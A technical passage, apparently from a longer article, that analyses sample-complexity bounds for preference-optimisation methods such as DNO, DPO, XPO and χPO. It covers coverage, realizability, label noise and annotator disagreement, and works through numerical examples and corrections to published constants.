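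The next step inverts the sigmoid, and here DNO avoids the exponential factor that appears under the Bradley-Terry model. With Bradley-Terry rewards, the true gap and the fitted gap can both lie where the sigmoid is flat, so a small error in the probability can correspond to a large error in the gap. In DNO the true gap is a difference between two win rates, which can't exceed 1, so the true probability always lies between 27% and 73%. A policy that predicts a very large gap predicts a probability close to 0 or 1, which is wrong by at least about 0.27. The largest gap a policy can predict, which the paper takes to be βR, is divided by 0.27 to show that the error in the gap is at most 3.7 × βR times the error in the probability. The bound is therefore polynomial in R. DNO's reward range is fixed at 1, so the exponential dependence on reward range that Huang and colleagues attribute to it is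 only a constant.

After this step, the error is in the difference between two implicit rewards. Substituting the formula for the target gives

r_t(x,y₁) − r_t(x,y₂) = β log(π_target(y₁|x)/π_t(y₁|x)) − β log(π_target(y₂|x)/π_t(y₂|x)).

Subtracting the learned policy's version of the right-hand side cancels π_t and leaves β(L(y₁) − L(y₂)), where L(y) = log(π_target(y|x)/π̂(y|x)). An error in the fitted win rates therefore directly measures a difference between the learned policy and the target.

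### Changing the distribution

So far the average of (L(y₁) − L(y₂))² is over the pairs in the data, but the last step requires the average when y₁ comes from the target and y₂ from the learned policy. Rosset and colleagues define C as the largest ratio of the second average to the first, over all policies that training could return.

This C can be much smaller than a ratio of probabilities. In the president example, the informative pairs are those with both names. They make up about 2% of pairs from the starting policy and 48% when the target and the learned policy both write the right name 60% of the time, so C is about 24. The worst-case bound multiplies the largest probability ratio for each policy, which gives 60 × 60 = 3,600. The paper states this bound with both ratios taken at the same response, which can make it too small when the two policies favour different responses.

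Long responses make worst-case ratios enormous, because a response's ratio is the product of its token ratios. If every token is 5% more likely under the new policy, a 200-token response is about 17,000 times more likely. *Enabling Token-wise Importance Sampling in Off-Policy RLVR with Proximal KL Regularization* (2026), which studies reinforcement learning from automatically checked answers, notes this exponential growth and offers a condition on the tokens' squared log-ratios, which add instead of multiplying.

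The definition also suggests that pairs drawn from the target itself would be close to ideal. A developer can get them by rejection sampling, generating responses from π_t and discarding some so that the rest follow the target distribution. But Rosset and colleagues expect the number of discarded samples to be comparable to C, so this saves little over using pairs from π_t directly. Samples from π_t can also serve as the opponents for estimating win rates.

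### From log-ratios to total variation

Expanding the square gives

average of (L(y₁) − L(y₂))² = E_target[L²] + E_learned[L²] + 2 KL(π_target ‖ π̂) KL(π̂ ‖ π_target).

The average of L is a KL divergence under the target policy and the negative of a KL divergence under the learned policy, so the product of divergences has a plus sign. The proof drops this product because it is never negative. Each remaining average of L² is at least the square of the average of |L|. The two averages of |L| add up to the sum over responses of (p + q)|log(p/q)|, where p and q are the two policies' probabilities. That sum is at least the total variation distance, which completes the proof.

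The paper's constant in this step is loose. Since |log(p/q)| is at least 2|p − q|/(p + q), the sum is at least four times the total variation distance. The squared distance is therefore at most one eighth of the average of (L(y₁) − L(y₂))².

### Checking the constants

Equation 18 in the paper, which converts probabilities back to gaps, has two faults. First, it assumes that the difference between two implicit rewards lies within ±βR. Each log-ratio can be anywhere from −R to R, so two of them can differ by up to 2R, and the correct range is ±2βR. Kim and colleagues keep the corresponding factor of 2 in their analysis of on-policy DPO.

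The paper's conversion factor, 3.7 × βR, is also too small when βR is small, because it shrinks to zero with βR while the inverse slope of the sigmoid is never below 4. Even if the range were ±βR, the formula would fail for βR below about 1.6. At βR = 1, for example, it gives 3.7, but the true maximum is 5.1. The factor 5.1 × max(1, 2βR) always works, and using it replaces R in the theorem with the larger of R and 1/(2β), up to a constant.

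The theorem is nevertheless correct as stated, because a simpler argument avoids the sigmoid altogether. When the win rates are exact, the data contain no noise. The target reproduces the difference in win rates on every sampled pair, so any policy with the smallest log loss must do the same. Now take a wrong candidate, and let h be its average squared log-ratio difference from the target over pairs. No single squared difference exceeds (4R)² = 16R², so the candidate is wrong on at least a fraction h/(16R²) of pairs. The chance that none of N sampled pairs reveals a mistake is at most exp(−Nh/(16R²)). A union bound over the class gives h ≤ 16R² log(|Π|/δ)/N for the learned policy. Multiplying by C and dividing by 8 gives

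average of TV(π̂, π_target)² ≤ 2 C R² log(|Π|/δ) / N.

### A worked example

With C = 4, R = 1, a log class size of 20, δ = 0.05 and N = 10,000, log(|Π|/δ) is 20 + 3 = 23. Without the constant of 2, the squared distance is 4 × 23/10,000 = 0.0092, so the distance is 0.096. Including the constant raises the distance to 0.14. The table changes one input at a time, also without the constant.

| Change to the example | Distance | Pairs needed for a distance of 0.1 |
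|---|---|---|
| None | 0.096 | 9,200 |
| C = 16 | 0.19 | 37,000 |
| R = 3 | 0.29 | 83,000 |
| Log class size = 200 | 0.28 | 81,000 |
| δ = 0.0005 | 0.11 | 11,000 |
| N = 100,000 | 0.030 | 9,200 |

Tripling R requires nine times as many pairs, while cutting the failure probability by a factor of 100 requires only 20% more. Class size matters far more for realistic models. With 4,096 linear weights and a million comparisons, the log class size is 57,000, and reaching a distance of 0.1 takes more than 20 million pairs.

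How large the coverage term C can be depends on R. If both responses in each pair come from π_t, every policy in the class gives any response at most e^R times its probability under π_t, so C is at most e^(2R). This bound is about 7.4 at R = 1 and 22,000 at R = 5. The explicit factor of R² is mild, but C can reintroduce an exponential dependence on R.

The KL coefficient β also affects the result through R, although it does not appear in the formula. The range of the target's log-ratios equals the range of win rates divided by β. If win rates run from 0.2 to 0.8 and β = 0.1, the log-ratios span 6, so R must be at least 3. Halving β doubles the smallest possible R, which quadruples the number of pairs even if C stays the same.

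Because win rates lie between 0 and 1, a distance of 0.1 means that the learned policy's win rate against any fixed opponent is within 10 percentage points of the target's, averaged over prompts. The theorem bounds the average squared distance, so it also limits how many prompts can have a large distance. In the example, the distance can exceed 0.3 on at most about 10% of prompts.

The learned policy is certain to beat π_t if the distance is less than β KL(π_target ‖ π_t). This condition is stricter than necessary when the responses have similar win rates. In the president example the threshold is 0.097, so a distance of 0.1 is slightly too large. But the two names' win rates differ by only 0.231, so a distance of 0.1 can lower the policy's win rate by at most 0.023, and the learned policy is still certain to beat π_t.

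### When the win rates are estimates

The theorem assumes that both win rates are known exactly for each of the N pairs. Rosset and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, and their practical algorithm estimates win rates from samples. For each prompt, the current policy writes five responses and GPT-4-Turbo writes a sixth. GPT-4-Turbo then scores all six side by side, and a response's estimated win rate is the share of the other five that it beats.

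With K independent opponents and one label against each, an estimated win rate r has a standard error of √(r(1 − r)/K). At K = 5 this can reach 0.22, and the standard error of the difference between two win rates can reach 0.32. The true difference in the president example is 0.231, so one estimate of it may easily have the wrong sign. Reducing the standard error of a win rate to 0.05 takes up to 100 opponents, and reducing it to 0.01 takes up to 2,500. With 100 opponents per response, 10,000 pairs require 2 million labels, unless pairs share opponents.

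Random noise averages out over many pairs, so training does not need an accurate win rate for each response. But noise weakens the guarantee because the learned policy no longer has to match the target on every sampled pair. The simple argument therefore fails, and the proof has to account for the sigmoid. With the maximum likelihood bound and the corrected slope factor, the constant rises from 2 to as much as 26 when 2βR is at least 1. In the worked example, the bound on the distance rises from 0.14 to 0.49, which makes the guarantee nearly useless.

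The sigmoid's curvature also introduces a bias, because training fits the average of σ(estimated difference), which is slightly closer to 1/2 than σ(true difference). With K = 5 opponents, the bias shifts the fitted difference in win rates by at most about 0.01. Dividing by β = 0.1 gives an error of at most about 0.1 in the log-ratios. This error shrinks in proportion to 1/K as opponents are added, but collecting more pairs does not reduce it.

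*Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) avoids the sigmoid by fitting each response's log-ratio to its win rate with a squared loss. Zero-mean noise then leaves the best fit unchanged. However, log Z_t(x) no longer cancels, so the paper replaces it with the constant 1/(2β), which is exact only if all responses sampled from π_t have the same win rate. If a judge compares all K sampled responses to a prompt with each other, the number of comparisons grows as K². The paper's convergence theorem, like that of Rosset and colleagues, covers only the version with exact win rates.

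The practical version of DNO also departs from the theorem by including GPT-4-Turbo's answer, which π_t did not write, among the five opponents of each sampled response. If a response beats π_t's other samples half the time and GPT-4-Turbo's answer 10% of the time, its estimated win rate will be 0.42 on average, while its true win rate against π_t is 0.5.

The algorithm also keeps only pairs with a wide margin in score and trains as if the better response were certain to win, although the target probability in the exact procedure never exceeds 73%. Rosset and colleagues justify this by multiplying the win rates and β by the same number c, which leaves the target policy unchanged. But the 3.7 in the conversion factor is 1 + e^c at c = 1, so increasing c brings back the exponential growth seen with the Bradley-Terry model. For a win-rate difference of 0.5 to correspond to a 95% probability,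 c must be 5.9, which raises the 3.7 to about 360.

Rosset and colleagues discard pairs with small margins partly because a larger scale worsens the sample complexity. When they tested this filter with ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset, keeping 42,000 of 63,000 pairs raised the model's win rate against GPT-4-Turbo from 9.6% to 11.6% on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0. This is weak evidence because the standard error of each figure could be about one percentage point, and removing mislabelled pairs could have had the same effect.

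### From reward error to suboptimality

The more common route works with a fitted reward r̂ and bounds the suboptimality of the policy π̂ that maximises expected r̂ minus the KL penalty. Let π_c be any comparator, meaning a policy that the learner hopes to match, such as the best policy under J_β. Song and colleagues prove that

J_β(π_c) − J_β(π̂) ≤ E_c[r − r̂] + E_learned[r̂ − r],

where E_c averages over the comparator's responses and E_learned over the learned policy's own. The proof takes two steps. Replacing r by r̂ in the objective changes each policy's value by its average reward error, because the KL penalty is the same either way. And on the objective with r̂, the comparator can't score higher than π̂, because π̂ is the maximiser. The result also holds for DPO, with the implicit reward as r̂. Adding a constant to r̂ changes the two averages by opposite amounts and so leaves the bound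 unchanged.

The inequality omits the amount by which π̂ beats the comparator on the fitted objective. Keeping it leads to the faster rates under KL regularisation, where suboptimality shrinks with the square of the reward error.

Both averages are over responses that may be rare in the data, so both need coverage. Song and colleagues pair one response from the comparator with one from the learned policy. If neither policy writes any response more than C times as often as the reference policy, the mean squared error on these pairs is at most C² times the error on the data, so the suboptimality bound is C times the root-mean-square error on the data. Huang and colleagues get a smaller factor by comparing each policy with the reference policy separately. Only one response in each pair then changes distribution, so the factor is √C for the comparator plus √C for the learned policy. If C is 100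 for both, the factor falls from 100 to 20.

### Why errors on the learned policy's own responses are worse

The comparator does not depend on the data, so there is no reason to expect the fitted reward to be especially inaccurate on its responses. But the learned policy favours responses whose fitted reward is too high. Nobody knows which responses it will favour until training is over, so the developer also can't check coverage in advance.

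A construction from Song and colleagues shows that a fitted reward with a small error on the data can still produce a policy with a large loss. The reference policy generates one response with probability 1/n⁴, and the fitted reward is too high by n on that response and correct on all others. With n = 10, the response has a probability of 0.0001 and the root-mean-square error on the data is 0.1. If all true rewards are equal and β = 1, the best policy is the reference policy, but the learned policy generates the overrated response 69% of the time. Its suboptimality is 5.7, all of it from the KL penalty. If the fitted reward were instead too low by 10 on the same response, the root-mean-square error would be identical, but the learned policy would only avoid a response that the reference policy almost never generates, and the loss would be about 0.0001.

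Song and colleagues also show that DPO can fail even when its implicit reward is nearly perfect on everything in the data. In their example, the reference policy generates only two of three possible responses. DPO returns a policy whose implicit reward is slightly too low on both, and the probability missing from them goes to the third. With an error of 0.01 and β = 0.1, the third response gets a probability of 9.5%. Since the reference policy never generates it, the KL divergence is infinite and J_β is minus infinity. This result requires a reference probability of exactly zero, which language models do not normally assign. If the reference probability were one in a million, the KL penalty from that response would be about 0.11, which is a real but modest loss unless the response is also very bad.

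Huang and colleagues give an example in which the expected reward itself falls sharply. A safe response has a reward of 0.5 and a reference probability of one half. Two rare responses each have a reference probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. One has a reward of 1 and the other a reward of 0, but the learner does not know which. All remaining responses have a reward of 0. For large n, there is a 14% chance that neither rare response appears in the data, in which case the learner cannot tell them apart from the labels. If it guesses wrong, with n = 1,000 and β = 0.05, the DPO policy produces the zero-reward rare response 96% of the time and has an expected reward of 0.02. A policy that always produced the safe response would have an expected reward of 0.5. The fitted reward is exactly right for the safe response, so the whole loss comes from errors on the learned policy's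 own responses.

A larger β would keep the learned policy closer to the reference policy, but would also limit how much it could use what can be learned from the data. Bounding the fitted reward helps somewhat. Song and colleagues show that if every fitted reward lies between −B and B, the learned policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is at most 2B/β, so the data need to cover only policies within that distance. The guarantee is then finite but can still be very weak, because a policy with a moderate KL divergence can generate some responses far more often than the reference policy does. At B = 1 and β = 0.1, the largest possible ratio between the two policies' probabilities for a response is e^20, or about 485 million.

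Sampling from the current policy addresses the problem more directly. *Back to Blackwell* (2026), which studies fine-tuning for several objectives at once, draws one response in each pair from the current policy. It measures every reward relative to the current policy's average, which those samples already cover, so only the comparator's responses need a coverage coefficient. The result applies to the average over T rounds and includes a further error that shrinks as 1/√T.

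DNO's one-round theorem has the same weakness as the reward-based bounds, because its C depends on responses from the learned policy. Rosset and colleagues expect C to stay moderate because fine-tuning usually does not change a model's behaviour much. That is plausible for an update with a large β, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

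## Checking that the policy class contains the target

The bounds on a single update assume that the policy class Π contains the update's target. If it doesn't, some error remains however many comparisons the developer collects. Theorems differ in how many targets they require Π to contain.

### Three forms of realizability

Single-target realizability requires only that Π contain the optimal policy for the regularised objective. Xie and colleagues assume it for Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO), their online version of DPO with an exploration bonus. Huang and colleagues assume it for χ² Preference Optimization (χPO), but their penalty adds a second divergence to the KL term, which changes the optimal policy, so a class can contain one target and not the other.

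Each reward function r in the reward class gives one policy, π_ref exp(r/β)/Z, and these policies make up Π. Under reward realizability, the true reward belongs to the reward class, so the target belongs to Π.

For a given β, the two conditions are equivalent. If Π contains π*, then the implicit reward of π* is the true reward minus β log Z(x), a shift that has no effect on comparisons. Conversely, suppose some policy in Π has an implicit reward equal to the true reward minus a shift c(x). Its probabilities are π_ref exp((r − c)/β), and they add up to 1 only if c(x) = β log Z(x), so the policy is π*. When β changes, however, a fixed policy class may no longer contain the target. In the president example, a class of two policies, which assign the right name probabilities of 1% and 60%, contains the target at β = 0.2. At β = 0.1, the target assigns the right name a probability of more than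 99%, so the class no longer contains it. A class built from rewards changes with β and still contains the target.

Despite the equivalence, a network that can score responses may not be able to generate them well. Suppose a correct proof has a reward of 1 and an incorrect one 0. A reward model only has to check the finished text, but a language model that matches the target policy has to adjust the probability of every token according to how often the reference policy would go on to finish the proof correctly from there. If the reference policy succeeds 1% of the time after one opening line and 10% after another, then at β = 0.2 the target raises the odds of the second opening relative to the first by a factor of 6.4.

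The strongest condition is closure, which requires Π to contain the update of every policy the training loop might reach. Rosset and colleagues need closure for DNO, but their printed assumption defines the updated policy without stating that Π contains it.

### Why repeated updates tend to need closure

The policy class needs to contain more than one target only if the target changes between rounds. XPO runs for many rounds, but its reward and reference policy stay fixed, so every round has the same target, π*. In DNO, both depend on the current policy, so each round has a new target. That target also depends on the errors of earlier rounds, which nobody can list in advance.

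A class can satisfy single-target realizability at every β and still fail closure in the first round. Take a poor, a fair and a good response with Bradley-Terry rewards of 0, 1 and 5, and a uniform reference policy. Let Π contain the policies with probabilities proportional to exp(θr), where θ is the only free weight. Setting θ = 1/β gives the best policy under J_β. In every policy in Π, the log-probability gap between the good and fair responses is four times the gap between the fair and poor ones.

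DNO's first update changes the log-probabilities in proportion to the win rates, which here are 0.26, 0.42 and 0.83. The gap between the top two win rates is only 2.6 times the gap between the bottom two, so the updated policy lies outside Π. Later updates change the log-probabilities in different proportions, because the win rates change as the policy improves. Against a policy that always writes the good response, the upper gap is about 43 times the lower one. A second free weight would solve the problem here, since two weights can produce any distribution that gives all three responses positive probability, but no such fix is available when the responses are all possible texts.

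Closure also conflicts with the assumption of bounded ratios. In the president example, with β = 0.046, each DNO update multiplies the odds of the right name by about 150, whatever the current policy is. Repeated updates increase the odds without limit, so no class with bounded ratios contains the update of every policy in it. Rosset and colleagues avoid this contradiction by requiring closure only from policies that the algorithm could return within T rounds. The class must still contain the updates of those policies. Ten exact updates lower the log-probability of the wrong name by about 45, so the ratio bound R must be at least that large.

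### How a missing target changes the bound

The maximum likelihood argument used realizability once, to show that the fitted candidate's log loss is no larger than the truth's. Suppose instead that the best candidate only comes within b of the true probability on every pair. Its expected log loss then exceeds the truth's by at most κb² per comparison, where κ is the slope factor at the largest reward gap. Training returns a candidate that fits the labels at least as well, so

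average of (p̂ − p*)² ≲ κb² + log(|Π|/δ)/N.

More comparisons shrink only the second term. With R_max = 1, κ is about 5, and a class that misses the target by 2 percentage points has a first term of 0.002. For a million candidates and δ = 0.05, the second term falls below that after about 8,200 comparisons. The first term still leaves an error of 4.5 percentage points, which goes through the same conversions as sampling error. Multiplying it by κ to get reward gaps, and by √C = 10 for a coverage coefficient of 100, gives 2.3, which is more than the reward range. A larger class reduces b but increases log |Π|, so a developer with few comparisons may do better with a smaller class that is slightly wrong.

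Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*, track this kind of error through many rounds. In each round the learner sees a prompt, samples one response and receives a noisy numerical score between 0 and 1 on average. It refits a reward function by least squares, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and samples the next response from the policy π_ref exp(r/β)/Z for the resulting reward. Let ζ be the largest error, over all prompts and responses, of the closest reward function in the class. The total suboptimality over T rounds, including the KL penalty, is at most of order

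(1/β) × [d log(|𝓡|T/δ) + Tζ²],

where |𝓡| is the number of candidate rewards. The eluder dimension d limits how often a new response can reveal disagreement among candidates that agree on the earlier data. The misspecification term in the total grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Averaged over rounds, it stays at ζ²/β while the other term shrinks. With β = 0.1, ζ = 0.05, d = 10, a million candidates and δ = 0.05, the shrinking term is 0.26 after 10,000 rounds and 0.028 after 100,000. The constant term is 0.025 throughout, so rounds beyond that point gain little.

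The square comes from the KL penalty. The suboptimality of any policy π under J_β is exactly β KL(π ‖ π*). A reward error of at most ζ shifts log-probabilities by order ζ/β, and the divergence scales with the square of that shift. If a reward function is within ζ of the truth everywhere, the loss is at most ζ²/(2β). The inequality from the previous section gives 2ζ for the same function, which is the better bound when β < ζ/4.

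The constant term may be too small. The theorem requires the constant λ in the uncertainty measure to be at least of order d + log(|𝓡|T/δ) + Tζ², but the bonus multiplies the uncertainty by only √log(|𝓡|T/δ). The usual argument for such bonuses requires a multiplier of at least √λ, and using one would change ζ² to dζ² in the bound. The constant term in the example would then rise to 0.25, which is probably the better figure for planning a run.

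The algorithm also requires ζ as an input. If it is unknown, Hong and colleagues suggest running copies of the algorithm with different guesses and choosing among them. Because ζ is a worst case, a single badly modelled response makes it large even if no policy generates that response. When rewards arrive over H steps, the misspecification term per round becomes H³ζ²/β. Hong and colleagues leave learning from comparisons to future work.

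### What DPO finds when its class is too small

Even if Π contains a policy close to the target, training may not produce it. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025), which does not fix the function linking rewards to preference probabilities, calls the policy that training produces a pseudo-target. This policy fits the preferences best, but it can differ from the policy in Π nearest the target. These two policies are guaranteed to be close only if the loss rises in proportion to distance from the target, and the paper's theorems do not cover the case where Π does not contain the target.

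Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what the pseudo-target is for DPO. With unlimited labels, DPO minimises

the sum over pairs of (number of comparisons) × KL(true preference probability ‖ predicted probability).

If Π contains the target, the minimum is zero and the number of comparisons for each pair does not affect the DPO solution. Otherwise, every policy in Π gets some pairs wrong, and the mix of pairs in the data determines which errors the DPO solution makes.

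The example has three responses, with rewards of 2 for the best, 1 for the middle and 0 for the worst after subtracting a constant. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third. Policies in Π give the best, middle and worst responses probabilities proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1, so raising the middle response's probability relative to the worst one's lowers the best one's. If nearly all comparisons are between the middle and worst responses, DPO makes θ positive, because the middle one wins 73% of them. The table gives the result for several mixes of comparisons at β = 1, with unlimited correct labels.

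| Comparisons used | Probability of best response | Expected reward | Expected reward minus KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | 33% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Middle against worst only | 9% | 0.85 | 0.58 |
| Each pair equally often | 48% | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| Middle against best only | 51% | 1.20 | 1.12 |
| Best against worst only | 87% | 1.75 | 1.09 |
| Best policy in the class under J_β | 66% | 1.42 | 1.15 |

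If the other two pairs are compared equally often, DPO moves in the wrong direction when more than about 65% of the comparisons are between the middle and worst responses. Gopalan and colleagues prove their general results for large β, where a linear approximation to the implicit rewards is accurate. In this example the differences in implicit reward are exactly linear in θ, so the reversal occurs at any β.

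Better coverage would not help, because the reference policy already gives every response a probability of one third, so no ratio exceeds 3. A two-stage method with the correct reward could not end below the reference policy's value of 1.00, because that policy is in the class and incurs no penalty.

The example also casts doubt on a more favourable result for DPO. Nika and colleagues find that when the true reward isn't linear in the features, DPO's extra error is β times the KL divergence from the best log-linear policy to the target. They say a suitable β can control this error. If "best" means best under J_β, their result can't hold for every dataset. When the dataset compares only the middle and worst responses, reducing β drives DPO towards always writing the middle response, which has a reward of 1, even though the same class contains policies with rewards arbitrarily close to 2.

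Resampling from the current policy reduces the damage here when both responses in each pair come from that policy, the reference policy stays fixed, and each round fits only the newest comparisons. Starting from the reference policy at β = 1, the probability of the best response rises to 48% after one round, 55% after two, and eventually about 63%, close to the 66% under the best policy in the class. If training used a squared loss on reward gaps instead of log loss, a policy that this procedure left unchanged would satisfy exactly the condition for a maximum of J_β within the class. The remaining gap between 63% and 66% comes from the sigmoid in the log loss.

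Gopalan and colleagues propose a different remedy, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response in the data. A constraint stops these numbers from changing the direction in which the true reward would move the policy. The numbers can then account for what the class cannot represent, and for large β the method approaches the best policy in the class. In their experiments, Llama 3.1 8B scored 25.4% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, before training on the UltraFeedback preference dataset, 27.1% after training with DPO, and 39.3% after training with AuxDPO. This shows that AuxDPO can help, but not that misspecification caused DPO's lower score, because the added numbers also change how strongly training fits each label.

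### Flipped labels

The policy class can be adequate and the preference model still wrong. The simplest case is an annotator who sometimes clicks the wrong button. If a mistake reverses each label with probability q, independently of the responses, a response with true win probability p wins in the data with probability

p̃ = (1 − q)p + q(1 − p), so p̃ − ½ = (1 − 2q)(p − ½).

The signal shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2q. If q is known, training can apply the same formula to every candidate's prediction before computing the log loss. The candidates then include the true probabilities of the observed labels whenever Π contains the target, and the maximum likelihood bound applies to p̃. Dividing by 1 − 2q to recover p gives

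average of (p̂ − p*)² ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / ((1 − 2q)² N).

The number of comparisons needed rises by a factor of 1.6 at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20% and 25 at 40%. At 50% the labels carry no information. Christiano and colleagues assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time. Half of those random answers would still be right, so the flip rate is 5% and the factor is 1.23.

This factor understates the harm when two responses have very different rewards. At a reward gap of 5, the worse response is rarely preferred, so with a 5% flip rate most of its recorded wins are errors. Measuring that gap to within 0.1 then takes about 148,000 labels instead of 15,000. The general bound remains valid because its κ² was already loose at wide gaps.

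Ignoring the flips leaves an error that more labels can't remove. With q = 10%, a true gap of 1 looks like 0.78. In the president example at β = 0.2, the learned policy writes the right name 33% of the time instead of 60%. Wide gaps shrink more, and none can appear larger than 2.2. For three responses with rewards of 0, 2.5 and 5, the two neighbouring gaps each look like 1.65, but the gap between the extremes looks like 2.14 instead of their sum, 3.3. No set of rewards fits all three gaps, so the policy DPO learns depends on the mix of pairs in the data even if Π contains every policy. In the bound for a missing target, unmodelled flips contribute at most q to b.

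*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) analyses DPO's minimiser without assuming that the Bradley-Terry model holds. DPO raises the probability of responses that are more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. Both distributions depend on how the developer built the dataset, and the paper concludes that DPO and the two-stage method can produce very different policies.

### Annotators who want different things

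Pooling labels from people with different rewards causes a similar problem, even if each person follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Suppose 70% of annotators have a reward for response A that is 1 higher than for response B, and the other 30% have one that is 4 lower. A's average reward is then 0.5 lower than B's. But A wins 51.7% of comparisons, because each label shows only which response the annotator chose, not how strongly they preferred it. If the reference policy writes the two equally often and β = 0.2, the best policy for the average reward writes A 8% of the time, while the policy fitted to pooled labels writes it 59% of the time.

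Whether this is an error depends on the developer's goal. The pooled probability is the correct target for a developer who wants responses that win most comparisons, though learning it requires the methods for preferences that no single reward explains. It is biased for one who wants the highest average reward. Let v be the variance of the reward gap across annotators. Because the sigmoid's curvature is bounded, the pooled probability differs from the sigmoid of the average gap by at most 0.048v. If Π contains the policy for the average reward, b in the bound for a missing target is therefore also at most 0.048v. This limit is 1.2 percentage points when annotators' gaps have a standard deviation of 0.5, and 25 points in the example, where v is 5.25.

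Records of who gave each label allow a better approach. Suppose A annotators fall into G groups, each with its own reward, and the developer knows G but not who belongs to which group. A candidate now consists of one policy per group and an assignment of annotators to groups. Counting these candidates in the same union bound gives

average of (p̂ − p*)² ≤ 2 [G log |Π| + A log G + log(1/δ)] / N.

With two groups, 1,000 annotators and a log class size of 57,000, the bracket is about 115,000, so separating the groups roughly doubles the comparisons needed. The squared error is averaged over all comparisons, so a group that supplies a tenth of them could have a squared error ten times the average. The developer must still decide how to combine the groups' rewards. A simple average gives more weight to a group that answers more consistently, because the Bradley-Terry model measures reward in units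 of each group's own noise, which makes that group's reward gaps larger.

### Checks on a real run

The most direct check is to have two randomly chosen annotators independently label each fresh pair, with a label of 1 if the first response won and 0 otherwise. For a model that predicts p̂, the product (label 1 − p̂)(label 2 − p̂) has expected value (p − p̂)² because the two labels are independent. Its average over the pairs estimates the squared error that the theorems bound. With 10,000 pairs the standard error is about 0.0025 or less, which is enough to detect a root-mean-square error of 10 percentage points (0.01 when squared) but not one of 3 points (0.0009).

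A large value might mean that the policy class doesn't contain the target, that there were too few comparisons, or that optimisation was incomplete. Repeating the measurement after training on different amounts of data helps to separate these causes, since sampling error shrinks with more data but the error from a missing target does not. The test covers only pairs like those in the sample, so it can miss errors on responses that the updated policy will favour.

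Changing the mix of training pairs tests for the problem that Gopalan and colleagues describe. A developer can train once on the original comparisons and once with some kinds of pair weighted more heavily, then compare the two policies. If Π contains the target and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model, the policies should differ only by sampling and optimisation noise, which the developer can measure by training on random subsets. A larger difference shows that at least one of these assumptions is false. Agreement between the policies is weaker evidence, because both mixes may leave out the pairs on which the class fails.

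Comparing three responses in pairs tests the preference model without involving the policy class. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that A beats B plus the log-odds that B beats C equal the log-odds that A beats C. With 100 labels per pair and fairly even matches, the standard error of the discrepancy between the two sides is about 0.35. In the 10% flip example the discrepancy is 1.2, which one such triple would probably reveal. Detecting small violations takes many triples, and the test doesn't distinguish violations caused by flipped labels from those caused by pooling annotators.

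Pairs with an obvious right answer can help estimate how often annotators mislabel. If annotators get 50 of 500 wrong, the flip rate on those pairs is 10%, with a standard error of 1.3 points. People may make more mistakes on harder pairs, where the correct answer is unknown, so 10% is probably a lower limit on the overall rate. To check whether annotators have different rewards, a developer can fit separate models to some annotators' labels and test whether each model predicts that annotator's held-out labels better than the pooled model does. An improvement is good evidence of disagreement, but the test doesn't cover people the developer never recruited.

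The developer needs to check closure in every round. In DNO, the target's implicit reward differences equal differences in win rate, which the developer can estimate on fresh pairs from the current policy. Two separate sets of opponents give two independent estimates, and multiplying their discrepancies from the learned policy cancels the noise as before. If the discrepancy persists after longer training on more pairs, Π probably doesn't contain that round's update. A small discrepancy is evidence only about that round, because the next update has a different target.

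## Limiting probability ratios by assumption, clipping or penalty

A policy class large enough to contain the target usually also contains policies that are very far from the reference policy. The bounds for one update are finite only if something limits that distance. DNO and XPO assume a limit on the probability ratios, while χPO also changes the penalty so that its target obeys a much tighter limit.

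### The assumption in DNO, XPO and χPO

Here z denotes the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). Rosset and colleagues, Xie and colleagues, and Huang and colleagues each limit a different quantity. Each limit must hold for every policy in the class, every prompt and every response.

| Algorithm | Quantity | Largest allowed size |
|---|---|---|
| DNO | Log-ratio to the previous round's policy | R |
| XPO | Log-ratio to the reference policy, log z | V_max/β |
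| χPO | Difference between two responses' values of β(z + log z) | V_max |

DNO's limit resets each round, so the policy can drift further from the reference policy as training goes on. With R = 3, five rounds allow a total log-ratio of 15.

V_max affects XPO's error bound much less than the reward range R_max does. The bound is proportional to V_max + R_max, so doubling V_max at most doubles it. R_max also enters through a factor of e^(2R_max), because the Bradley-Terry sigmoid is nearly flat when the reward gap is wide. Raising R_max from 1 to 2 therefore multiplies the bound by at least 7.4, and the number of comparisons needed for the same error bound by at least 55.

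Dependence on coverage can make a bound even larger. Limiting log z to V_max/β guarantees only that z is at most exp(V_max/β), which is about 485 million at V_max = 1 and β = 0.05. Any bound that depends on how well the reference policy covers the policy class could contain a number that large. XPO's bound avoids this by using coverability instead.

The policy class must contain the target policy, which limits how small V_max can be. If the rewards for some prompt fill their whole range, the target policy's log-ratios span an interval of length R_max/β, so XPO's V_max must be at least R_max/2.

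### Long responses

The assumption is demanding for long text because token ratios multiply. If a new policy raises the log-probability of each of 500 tokens by 0.05 nats (about a 5% increase in probability), the whole response has a log-ratio of 25 and a ratio of e^25, or about 7 × 10^10. At β = 0.05, XPO's assumption allows this with a V_max of only 1.25, but the coverage it guarantees is then no better than 7 × 10^10.

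The average ratio can be far smaller than the maximum. In *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support*, a survey of such ratios across several sciences, Chen, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) show that if the ratios at each step are independent and identically distributed, a sequence's mean squared ratio equals that of one step, raised to the power of the sequence's length. The mean square under the reference policy equals the average ratio under the new policy, which is the coverage coefficient Huang and colleagues use.

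Suppose a reference policy chooses each token from two equally likely options, and a new policy raises the log-probability of one option by 0.05. Over 500 tokens, the ratio of the new policy's probability to the reference policy's averages only 3.7 across the new policy's responses, because most responses mix favoured and disfavoured tokens. Over 2,000 tokens, the average is about 190, while the maximum is above 10^43. Small changes spread over many tokens can therefore leave average coverage moderate while badly violating the bounded-ratio assumption, which limits the maximum.

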